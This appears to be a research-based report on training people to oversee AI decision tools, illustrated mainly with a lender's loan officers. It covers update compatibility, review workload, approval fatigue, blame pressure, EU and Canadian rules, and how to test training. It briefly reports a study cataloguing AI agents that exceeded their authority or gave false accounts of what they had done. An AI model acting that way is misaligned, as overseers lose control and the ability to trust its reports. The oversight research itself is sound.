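| AI alone | 900 | 915 |
| Officer ignores the AI on new businesses only | 870 + 42 = 912 | 858 + 42 = 900 |

The AI now gets 15 more decisions right, but the officer working with it gets 12 fewer right, even though she did exactly what she was trained to do. She would now do better to follow the AI on every application.

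Bansal and colleagues measured an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Here that is 888 of 900, or 98.7%. This score reflects the 12 new errors but not the override rule that is now out of date. Bansal and colleagues also trained new models with an extra penalty for errors that the old model hadn't made. On data about reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, this often made an update much more compatible with little loss of accuracy.

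A lender that buys its AI can't usually retrain it in this way, but it can keep a fixed set of past applications with known outcomes and run each new version on them before officers see it. The lender should retrain officers if the update changes the best action for any group they learned about, creates a new group with many errors, or changes what a confidence score means. Otherwise, a short notice is enough. Vendors sometimes change a system without telling customers, so the lender should also run the same test on a schedule. It would help if the contract required notice of updates and let the lender keep the old version until officers have practised with the new one.

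### More output than anyone can check

Suppose an officer has 500 minutes a week to review an AI's decisions. The AI is wrong on 10% of cases, and she catches 60% of its errors when she spends ten minutes on a case. If she has more than 50 cases, she picks 50 at random and spends ten minutes on each.

| Cases per week | Minutes per case if she looks at all of them | AI errors | Errors she catches in 50 full reviews | Errors that get through |
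|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 500 | 1 | 50 | 3 | 47 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 (six seconds) | 500 | 3 | 497 |

A more accurate AI only partly solves the problem. If the AI handles 500 cases a week and is wrong on 1% of them, it makes five errors, the same as in the first row. But her 50 random reviews would catch 0.3 of them on average, because the errors are spread over ten times as many cases.

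She can glance at everything instead. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the AI's particular weaknesses, concentrated on borderline marks, or chose answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Choosing easy, enjoyable answers may keep people motivated, but it is a poor way to find errors. The study looked at how participants experienced the work, so it doesn't show which approach caught the most mistakes.

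AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, make the volume harder to manage. An operator may have to follow the agent's plan, the software it uses, its changes to files and its written reasoning, which all appear faster than she can read. Many agents stop to ask for approval, but Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people approve one request after another and stop paying attention to them. They cite research on experienced programmers who trusted an agent's plan to describe what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests. Developers may also train later models on people's approvals, so careless approvals could teach agents to repeat mistakes.

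Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on other people's research and report no experiment of their own. They recommend that employers rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and help them keep their own skills. They also argue that developers should add pauses at important points and make it easier to work out what an agent has been doing. An agent that asks before deleting a customer's records, but not before opening each file, interrupts its operator less often and for more serious decisions.

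Operators also need to know what kinds of failure to look for. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used software to find 4,367 descriptions of agent failures in 163,487 Reddit posts, and sorted them into 23 types. These included agents that exceeded their authority, gave a false account of what they had done, or ran for a long time without making progress. The 73 experienced users who rated the types considered the more severe failures harder to notice, which is a problem for anyone who relies on users to spot them.

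People who had experienced a type of failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who had not. Experience may teach people what to look for, or people who never noticed a failure may not have known they had experienced it. The ratings were also opinions, as nobody tested whether users could find the failures. But users often didn't remember failures they had experienced until Mittal and colleagues described a concrete example, so a trainer who wants to know what has gone wrong should show operators examples instead of asking an open question.

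### Spending review time where it helps most

An officer who can review only 50 of 500 cases can sometimes catch more errors by choosing those where the AI is least confident than by choosing at random. If the AI is right on 60% of those 50 cases, they contain 20 errors. She would catch 12 of them, compared with three in a random sample. But if she reviewed only these cases, she would never see the AI's confident mistakes, so she should keep a few of her reviews for randomly chosen cases.

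This assumes that the lender already knows where the AI is unreliable. If it doesn't, it has to find out with the same limited supply of human checks. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide those checks among many tasks. When the reliability of the AI on each task is known, the best number of checks is proportional to

√(importance × remaining uncertainty / cost per check).

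Remaining uncertainty is how much people's answers still vary after accounting as fully as possible for the AI's prediction. In a survey with 68 questions, it was about ten times as high for the hardest question as for the easiest. If both questions mattered equally and cost the same to check, the hardest should get about three times as many checks, because the number of checks should be proportional to the square root of the remaining uncertainty.

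When reliability isn't known in advance, the researchers' software estimates it as the checks come in. It makes a deliberately high estimate of the uncertainty remaining in each task, then sends the next check where, by that estimate, it would help most for its cost. The estimate is raised more for tasks with few checks, so the software doesn't ignore a task that looked easy after two or three lucky results. In simulations, this method needed up to 22.7% fewer checks than an even split for the same accuracy. In the real survey, it saved up to 4.5%, which may not justify the work of setting it up. Ye and colleagues wanted accurate averages, such as the share of customers who like a product. A lender could therefore use their method to learn how often its AI errs on each kind of loan, but not to decide which individual loan to overrule.

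Employers also have to choose which cases people should decide and what the AI should tell them. There are far too many possible arrangements to test them all. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, employers need to measure only one curve, which plots how often people are right at each probability the AI gives. To measure it, the employer shows people the AI's estimated probability for each case and records their accuracy. The AI's probabilities must be well calibrated. People should decide cases at the probabilities where they are right more often than the AI, and the AI should decide the rest.

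They tried this with 1,501 people recruited online, who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access, and could search the web themselves.

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | AI alone is right | People who see the estimate are right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | The AI |
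| 57% | 57% | 64% | A person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | The AI |

The full curve gave a simple rule in which the AI decides cases where its estimate is below 33% or above 69%, and people decide the rest.

The curve bends upwards throughout, which means people should see the exact estimate for every case they decide. For example, if half the statements were at 24% and half at 81%, and people knew only the average of about 53%, the curve predicts that they would be right roughly 63% of the time. With the separate estimates they are right 76% of the time. If a more confident estimate made people much lazier, the curve could bend the other way, and a vaguer figure would be better. Participants did spend about 40% less time on statements when the AI was certain than when it was at 50%, but this wasn't enough to change the conclusion.

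The researchers then tested five arrangements on new participants. The times below average over all statements, including those that nobody had to read.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's estimates | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the exact estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough estimates | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
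| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its individual estimates | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its estimates | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The AI would have been right on about 73.3% of cases if it had decided them all, so people did improve accuracy. Almost all the benefit came from dividing the work between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The predictions from the first group were within 1.6 points of the results in all five arrangements, which is good evidence for the method in this task.

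Participants relied too little on the AI, mainly because of overconfidence in their own evidence rather than distrust of the software. 29% of the statements they called certainly false were true. An employer who wants to keep people involved in confident cases might therefore do better to show operators their own mistakes than to advertise the AI's accuracy.

A lender could draw the same curve from past applications if officers had seen the AI's probability and the lender knows the outcomes. It would have to redraw the curve after each major AI update or officer training course, since either can change how often officers are right. When the AI's estimate is 81%, it is still wrong in 19 cases out of 100, and no person would see those errors unless the lender reviewed a random sample. Officers who decide only uncertain cases would get out of practice on the rest. They should still be able to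 take back a case when they have private information about it.

### Pressure to agree

Operators with the skill and time to override an AI can still choose not to because of what happens to them if they are wrong. Albright's bail study gives the clearest evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without telling people anything new. Judges in Kentucky could already hear whether software rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation against requiring money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The risk calculation stayed the same, and high-risk defendants got no recommendation.

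Judges had released about 31% of the low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without demanding money. That share rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases. The risk ratings themselves may have caused some of the change, because the law also required judges to consider them, which Albright estimates they had done in only about 80% of cases. Allowing for this gives the increase of 30–40% in borderline cases. The change was also about 15 points for people accused of minor offences who had none of the software's risk factors, whom a judge could recognise as low risk with little help from software.

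The results fit Albright's explanation that judges risk less blame when they follow a recommendation. But the study had no direct measure of blame, and judges may simply have done what they thought the new law wanted. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the court's officer a reason as short as "flight risk", so the pressure didn't come from a difficult procedure.

Blame changes how sure an operator must be before it makes sense for her to override. By the earlier formula, the officer should override when she is more than 50% sure she is right, if both kinds of mistake cost the lender the same. But suppose a wrong override means an awkward meeting with her manager, while nobody asks about a wrong acceptance, so that the first is four times as bad for her as the second. She will then override only if she is more than 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, sure. In 20 disagreements where she has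 a 65% chance of being right, she will follow the AI and get about seven right, when she would have got about 13 right by overriding it.

Targets can have the same effect, even if nobody mentions overrides. Suppose an officer works 420 minutes a day and needs five minutes to accept the AI's advice, but 20 to override it, because she has to phone an employer and write down her reasons. She has time for eight overrides a day if her target is 60 applications, but only one if it is 80. A manager who raises the target by a third may see overrides almost disappear and conclude that the AI has improved.

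Hierarchy matters because an override has no effect unless someone has the power to uphold it. Faas and colleagues cite work by Sterz and others that lists what an effective overseer needs: the means to step in, enough knowledge to see a problem, control over her own conduct and the motivation to do the job properly. An officer whose manager routinely reverses her overrides without reading her reasons lacks the means to step in, even if overriding is part of her job description. However, workers at the child-maltreatment hotline overrode faulty scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval.

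An employer can reduce these pressures by making agreeing as demanding as disagreeing. It could ask for written reasons on a random sample of acceptances as well as on overrides, and count the extra time for an override separately from the daily target. If a manager reverses an override, the log should record the manager's reason and what happened later, so the organisation can see whose judgement was better. Using the log to punish people would bring the pressures back. Where an employer wants an independent opinion, it could show "12% risk of default" without adding "approve". Kentucky's legislature had chosen a threshold that produced recommendations of leniency for 90% of defendants, when judges had been lenient with 32%. An employer that sets a threshold like that is making policy, and should expect operators to follow it even where they have doubts.

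### What the law requires in December 2026

Three articles of the European Union's AI Act are relevant here. The Act uses "operator" for companies such as the developer of a system, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. In the Act, an organisation that develops a system or sells it under its own name is a "provider", and one that uses a system in its work, such as a lender that buys credit software, is a "deployer".

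Article 4 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, at first required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, weakened this duty, so they must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among staff and others who use AI on their behalf. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the European Commission had first proposed removing the duty from companies altogether. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and was a particular burden on small ones.

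Companies therefore still have to do something, such as run a course or issue guidance, but AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) points out that they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level of AI literacy. National regulators gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, though Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can begin only in countries that have set up the authorities. A lender could comply with Article 4 by giving the kind of general course that makes staff more suspicious of both good and bad advice.

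Articles 14 and 26 come closer to strategic AI literacy, but apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An officer who knows where the AI fails but isn't allowed to overrule it wouldn't meet that standard.

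The Omnibus postponed both articles. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as recruitment and creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't count on another delay. A system already in use before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, though public authorities have separate rules. A lender could therefore keep an old system outside these rules for years, and its officers may need retraining when a major update brings the system under the rules.

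Neither article sets a pass mark, a minimum review time or a rate at which overseers must catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that oversight rules in general list what overseers should be able to do but barely address whether they can realistically do it at each decision. An officer could have a certificate, the formal authority to override and a button for doing so, yet have only six seconds per case.

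Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has covered federal government decisions since 2019, is more specific about training. It sorts systems into four levels by likely impact. At the third and fourth levels, staff must complete training courses and a person must make the final decision. At the fourth, the department must also repeat the training and have a way to verify that staff completed it. A department can use an attendance list to prove that it met the training rule, but the list doesn't show whether staff can tell a wrong recommendation from a right one.

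## Testing whether training improves joint decisions

An organisation can test a course fairly by choosing at random which operators take it first, then giving trained and untrained operators the same cases and the same version of the AI. If it only compares operators' results before and after the course, they may have improved through practice or because the vendor updated the AI in between.

### What to compare

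The loan officer's figures from the earlier example show why a test needs four results.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Operator alone | 80.0% |
| AI alone | 90.0% |
| Untrained operator with AI | 89.0% |
| Trained operator with AI | 92.0% |

The effect of the course is the difference between the last two rows, or three points. A lender that compared only the first row with the last would credit the course with 12 points, although nine come from having the AI. The second row, the AI's result alone, shows whether the lender gains anything by letting officers overrule the system. It is the easiest to obtain because it takes no one's time, but researchers often leave it out. Of the 67 diagnostic studies in Strong and colleagues' review that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone.

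Operators can supply the first row by recording a judgement on each case before they see the advice. This also shows whether the course made them better at judging applicants or only better at using the AI. But deciding first may change the result. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, reviewed 45 studies. In one that varied the order, clinicians did better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment. If operators normally see the advice at once, the test should present some cases that way.

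The untrained group should spend as long on ordinary practice cases as the trained group spends on the course. Otherwise extra practice could explain any difference between the groups. Trained officers may pass on what they learned to untrained colleagues in the same branch, which would make the course look less useful than it is. The lender can avoid this by choosing whole branches at random for training, though it will then need more officers, because people in the same branch tend to decide alike.

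### Which cases to use

The test cases need known answers, the private information operators would normally have, and mistakes the AI actually makes. They also need a realistic share of right and wrong advice, because that share can change the result. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people using one display accepted 67.8% of correct advice and overrode 43.8% of wrong advice. With another display, they accepted 77.4% and overrode 35.4%. The AI was right in 75% of trials, so people made the right choice about 62% of the time with the first display and 67% with the second. If half the advice had been wrong, they would have been right about 56% of the time with either display.

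When an AI seldom errs, a realistic test contains too few mistakes to measure how well operators catch them. The lender can add more and correct for this afterwards. In the example, the untrained officer is right on 95.6% of the applicants the AI gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. After training, the figures are 97.8% and 40%. Weighting them by the AI's real record gives

0.9 × 97.8% + 0.1 × 40% = 92.0%

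and the same sum gives 89.0% for the untrained officer. This works only if operators treat the advice as they would at work, and people who notice that half of it is wrong will probably become more suspicious. Planting a few errors among several weeks of old cases would be slower but more realistic.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how much the set-up matters. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. This is strong evidence that wrong advice can mislead experts, but it doesn't show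 how often that happens in a clinic, where the AI is real and its error rate may be quite different.

### How many operators a test needs

Suppose the lender wants to detect a rise in joint accuracy from 89% to 92%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power), and no more than a 5% chance of finding a difference if the course does nothing. The number of decisions needed in each group is

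7.85 × (0.89 × 0.11 + 0.92 × 0.08) / 0.03² ≈ 1,500.

The figure 7.85 comes from the 80% and the 5%. The terms in brackets measure how much the results vary by chance, and 0.03 is the rise.

This formula treats every decision as independent, as if 1,500 officers had each judged one applicant. In practice, some officers are better than others, so two decisions by the same officer tell the lender less than two decisions by different officers. If each officer makes 50 decisions and the correlation between an officer's results is 0.05, the lender has to multiply the number by

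1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45.

Each group then needs about 5,150 decisions, or 103 officers deciding 50 cases each. Giving each officer 100 cases would reduce this only to 89 officers, and no number of cases would bring it below 75. Recruiting more officers therefore helps much more than lengthening the test.

Few organisations have 206 operators available for a test. With 20 in each group, a lender could reliably detect only a rise of about six points, to 95%, which is almost as much as perfect overriding could achieve. If a test that small finds no difference, the course may still have worked. Small samples are common in this field. When Jackson and colleagues looked for clinical studies with at least 30 decision-makers, they rejected 222 papers for having too few.

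The calculation also assumes that the course works for the average officer. If only about half the officers benefit, as with the lessons in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), the average rise is 1.5 points instead of three, and the test needs about 6,400 decisions per group before allowing for the correlation.

A lender needs fewer officers if it tests only the cases where officer and AI disagreed at first. In the example, training raises accuracy on those cases from 68% to 82%, a much bigger gain than the three points across all cases. Detecting it takes about 155 disagreements per group. An officer who judges 50 applicants will disagree with the AI about 11 of them, so 21 officers per group are enough if the correlation is again 0.05. The correlation may well be higher, because officers may differ most in how they handle disagreements. At 0.2, the test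 would need 42 officers per group. The lender should still report accuracy on all cases, because the course may also change officers' first judgements and therefore which cases count as disagreements.

### Testing again months later

A test on the day of the course measures what operators can do while the lessons are fresh. The lender should repeat the test after three and six months, using new cases of similar difficulty so nobody can rely on remembered answers. It should try to retest everyone from both groups, because the people who drop out may be the ones the course helped least.

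Operators also change simply by working with an AI. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice dealt with this. They define four effects, which the following invented figures for officers' accuracy after six months illustrate.

| Previous six months | With AI now | Without AI now |
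|---|---|---|
| Worked with AI | 87% | 77% |
| Worked without AI | 89% | 80% |

The immediate effect is the change when officers first receive the AI, here a gain of nine points (from 80% to 89%). The habituation effect is the difference between officers who are used to the AI and officers seeing it for the first time, here a loss of two points. The global effect is the sum of these two, a seven-point gain from using the AI throughout instead of never. The skilling effect is the three-point loss among officers who have the AI taken away, compared with those who never had it.

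In many trials, people see the AI's advice on some of their cases but not on others. With these officers, such a trial could compare 87% with 77% and find a ten-point benefit, but three of those points would exist only because the officers have become worse at working alone.

To separate the effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning people to use the AI throughout, never use it, or start or stop using it at different dates. They designed this to test an AI that stays the same during the trial, but a lender could stagger its courses in a similar way. Officers still waiting for the course would be the comparison group, and the lender could track how quickly the benefit fades in each group that has taken it.

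### What the pooled evidence shows

Most experiments on people working with AI haven't tested training, but together they show how much room there is for training to help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, it expressed each difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

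| Person and AI together, compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where the person was stronger | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average, giving the task to whichever of the two was stronger would have worked better still. The combination did better than either alone when the person was the stronger one. One set of experiments tested two tasks with the same display and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. On bird pictures, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding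 when to trust the AI, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

The same researchers have since had AI agents repeat their analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured the AI alone. Better models have therefore not closed the gap by themselves. Results were better where people and AI did different parts of the task, though this doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

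Health-care studies have had similar results. Qian (2026), in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, summarises a meta-analysis by Liu and others of 52 such studies. It found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that clinicians working with AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

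There is much less evidence on language models. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten eligible studies but could pool only two for overall scores in diagnosis and treatment. Clinicians with a model scored 4.9 percentage points higher on average. But a new study's result would be expected to fall anywhere from 32 points lower to 41 points higher, so the average is of little use to a hospital trying to predict its own result.

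These averages don't show what trained operators can do. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. They found that the typical study gave people no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right, and that people worked through a median of 30 cases in a single session. Only ten papers included groups that learned the correct answers as they went.

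In those groups, person and AI together did 0.12 better than the stronger of the two, while in the rest they did 0.17 worse. When the AI explained its advice, the gap was wider, and they did 0.30 better with feedback and 0.31 worse without it. Perhaps people need feedback to learn which explanations to believe. But the estimates are uncertain, and only 24 results combined explanations with feedback. No study had randomly varied whether people got feedback, so something else about these experiments may explain the difference.

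### Trials of training itself

The strongest evidence about training comes from experiments that gave it to some people and not to others. These experiments are few and small, and the last one in the table wasn't randomised.

| Trial | Participants | Training | Trained compared with untrained | When tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | 36 Estonian school students aged 18–19 | Four-minute text about ChatGPT | Accepted wrong advice: 48.7% v 55.9% (could be chance). Rejected right advice: 36.8% v 19.1% | Same session |
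| Mozannar and colleagues | Volunteers, about 50 per group in the traffic-light task | Ten lessons on where the AI fails | Joint accuracy: 82.6% v 77.2% on traffic lights, 74.4% v 75.0% on exam questions | Same session |
| Bahner and colleagues | About two dozen engineering students | Practice that included two planted misses | Overlooked the next miss: 18.2% v 80% | Within hours |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 88 students | One planted wrong diagnosis | Followed a later wrong diagnosis: 4.5% v 20.4% | About two hours later |
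| Clerc and colleagues (not randomised) | 116 pupils aged 13–15 | Two-hour workshop | Accepted poor prompts: 51.5% v 66.7%. Slightly better final answers | Two days later |

The specific lessons and planted errors did better than the general text, but each trial measured something different, so the table doesn't show which method works best. Bahner and Reichenbach tested whether people caught the machine's mistakes, but their figures don't show whether the same people rejected more good advice. None of the participants was a professional doing their own job, and the longest delay between training and testing was two days.

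The Estonian trial shows that people can learn about AI without making better decisions about when to use it. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave students eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of them wrong. Students who had read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but they made the right choice about whether to use its answer only 57% of the time, compared with 62% in the control group. If ChatGPT had been right on 90% of the puzzles and the students had behaved the same way, the figures would have been 62% for those who had read the full text and 77% for the control group.

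The trial was too small to be conclusive. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who had read the training text in under 30 seconds, and removing careless readers from only one group can bias a comparison. They cite two earlier experiments in which, unlike in their own trial, brief instruction helped. A five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, and Chiang and Yin reduced over-reliance with a short warning that AI does worse on unfamiliar data. Those experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT.

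Questionnaires can also miss a change in behaviour. After Fan and colleagues trained people by role-play, the trained group rated their ability to recognise when an AI was trying to persuade them at 5.5 out of 7, about the same as the control group's 5.4. Yet the AI persuaded fewer of the trained group. In Jackson and colleagues' review, the few studies that looked at clinicians' knowledge of AI found that this knowledge either made no difference to their decisions or made those decisions worse. An organisation that tests only what people know after a course could therefore overestimate or underestimate the course's effect.

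### From the laboratory to the workplace

Short experiments may understate what training can do at work. An operator sees thousands of cases from one system, often learns how they turned out, and has more reason to care than an online participant paid for half an hour. Laboratory tasks also usually give the person and the AI the same material, which leaves out the private information that was the main advantage of the best bail judges.

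Other features of experiments make training look more effective than it would be at work. Participants take the test while the lesson is fresh, on cases much like the practice ones, without customers waiting or a manager asking why they overruled the system. They may also guess that the researchers are interested in the AI's mistakes, and so look for those mistakes. Published results may be too favourable as well. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, smaller experiments showed larger benefits from AI, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

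Prepared cases can also leave out part of the job. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes a live test in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with an ultrasound probe and an AI judged the lumps they found. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe, because the angle and pressure changed the images it received. The operators made the right decision about whether to recommend a biopsy 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's answer and 69.2% after. Five patients are too few for firm conclusions, but a course that used only stored images would not have shown operators that their own scanning could cause the AI's mistakes.

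A lender can therefore use a laboratory test to reject courses that don't work even under good conditions, then try the remaining courses in a few randomly chosen branches. It should measure repayments and the time officers take in those branches, as well as accuracy on test cases. Few researchers measure real outcomes. Of the 26 studies of treatment decisions in Strong and colleagues' review, four measured what happened to patients.

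### When the AI improves faster than the training

A more accurate AI can make a course look more effective even though the course can add less to what the AI achieves alone. Suppose the untrained officer uses the 99% accurate system from the earlier example, where she is right in only six of 202 disagreements. If she still overrides it in half of the disagreements where she is right and a quarter of those where it is right, she makes three correct overrides and 49 wrong ones, and joint accuracy is 94.4%.

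A course that taught her to always follow the system would raise this to 99.0%. That is a bigger gain than the three points in the original example, but the lender could get the same result by not letting her override the system. Only training that helps her find the system's remaining mistakes can do better than the AI alone, and even perfect overriding would reach only 99.6%.

Such a small gain is very hard to detect. To tell 99.3% accuracy from 99.0%, the lender would need about 14,700 decisions per group if every decision were independent. With 50 decisions per officer and the same correlation as before, it would need about 1,000 officers per group. When a test needs that many officers, it makes more sense to measure how officers respond to planted errors, then use the system's real error rate to calculate the effect on joint accuracy.

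The AI may also change during a six-month trial. The lender can save the old version's answers and reuse them in the retest, so that any change in results comes from the officers and not the software. If a new version alone does better on the test cases than trained officers did with the old one, the lender needs to test whether the officers' overrides still help.
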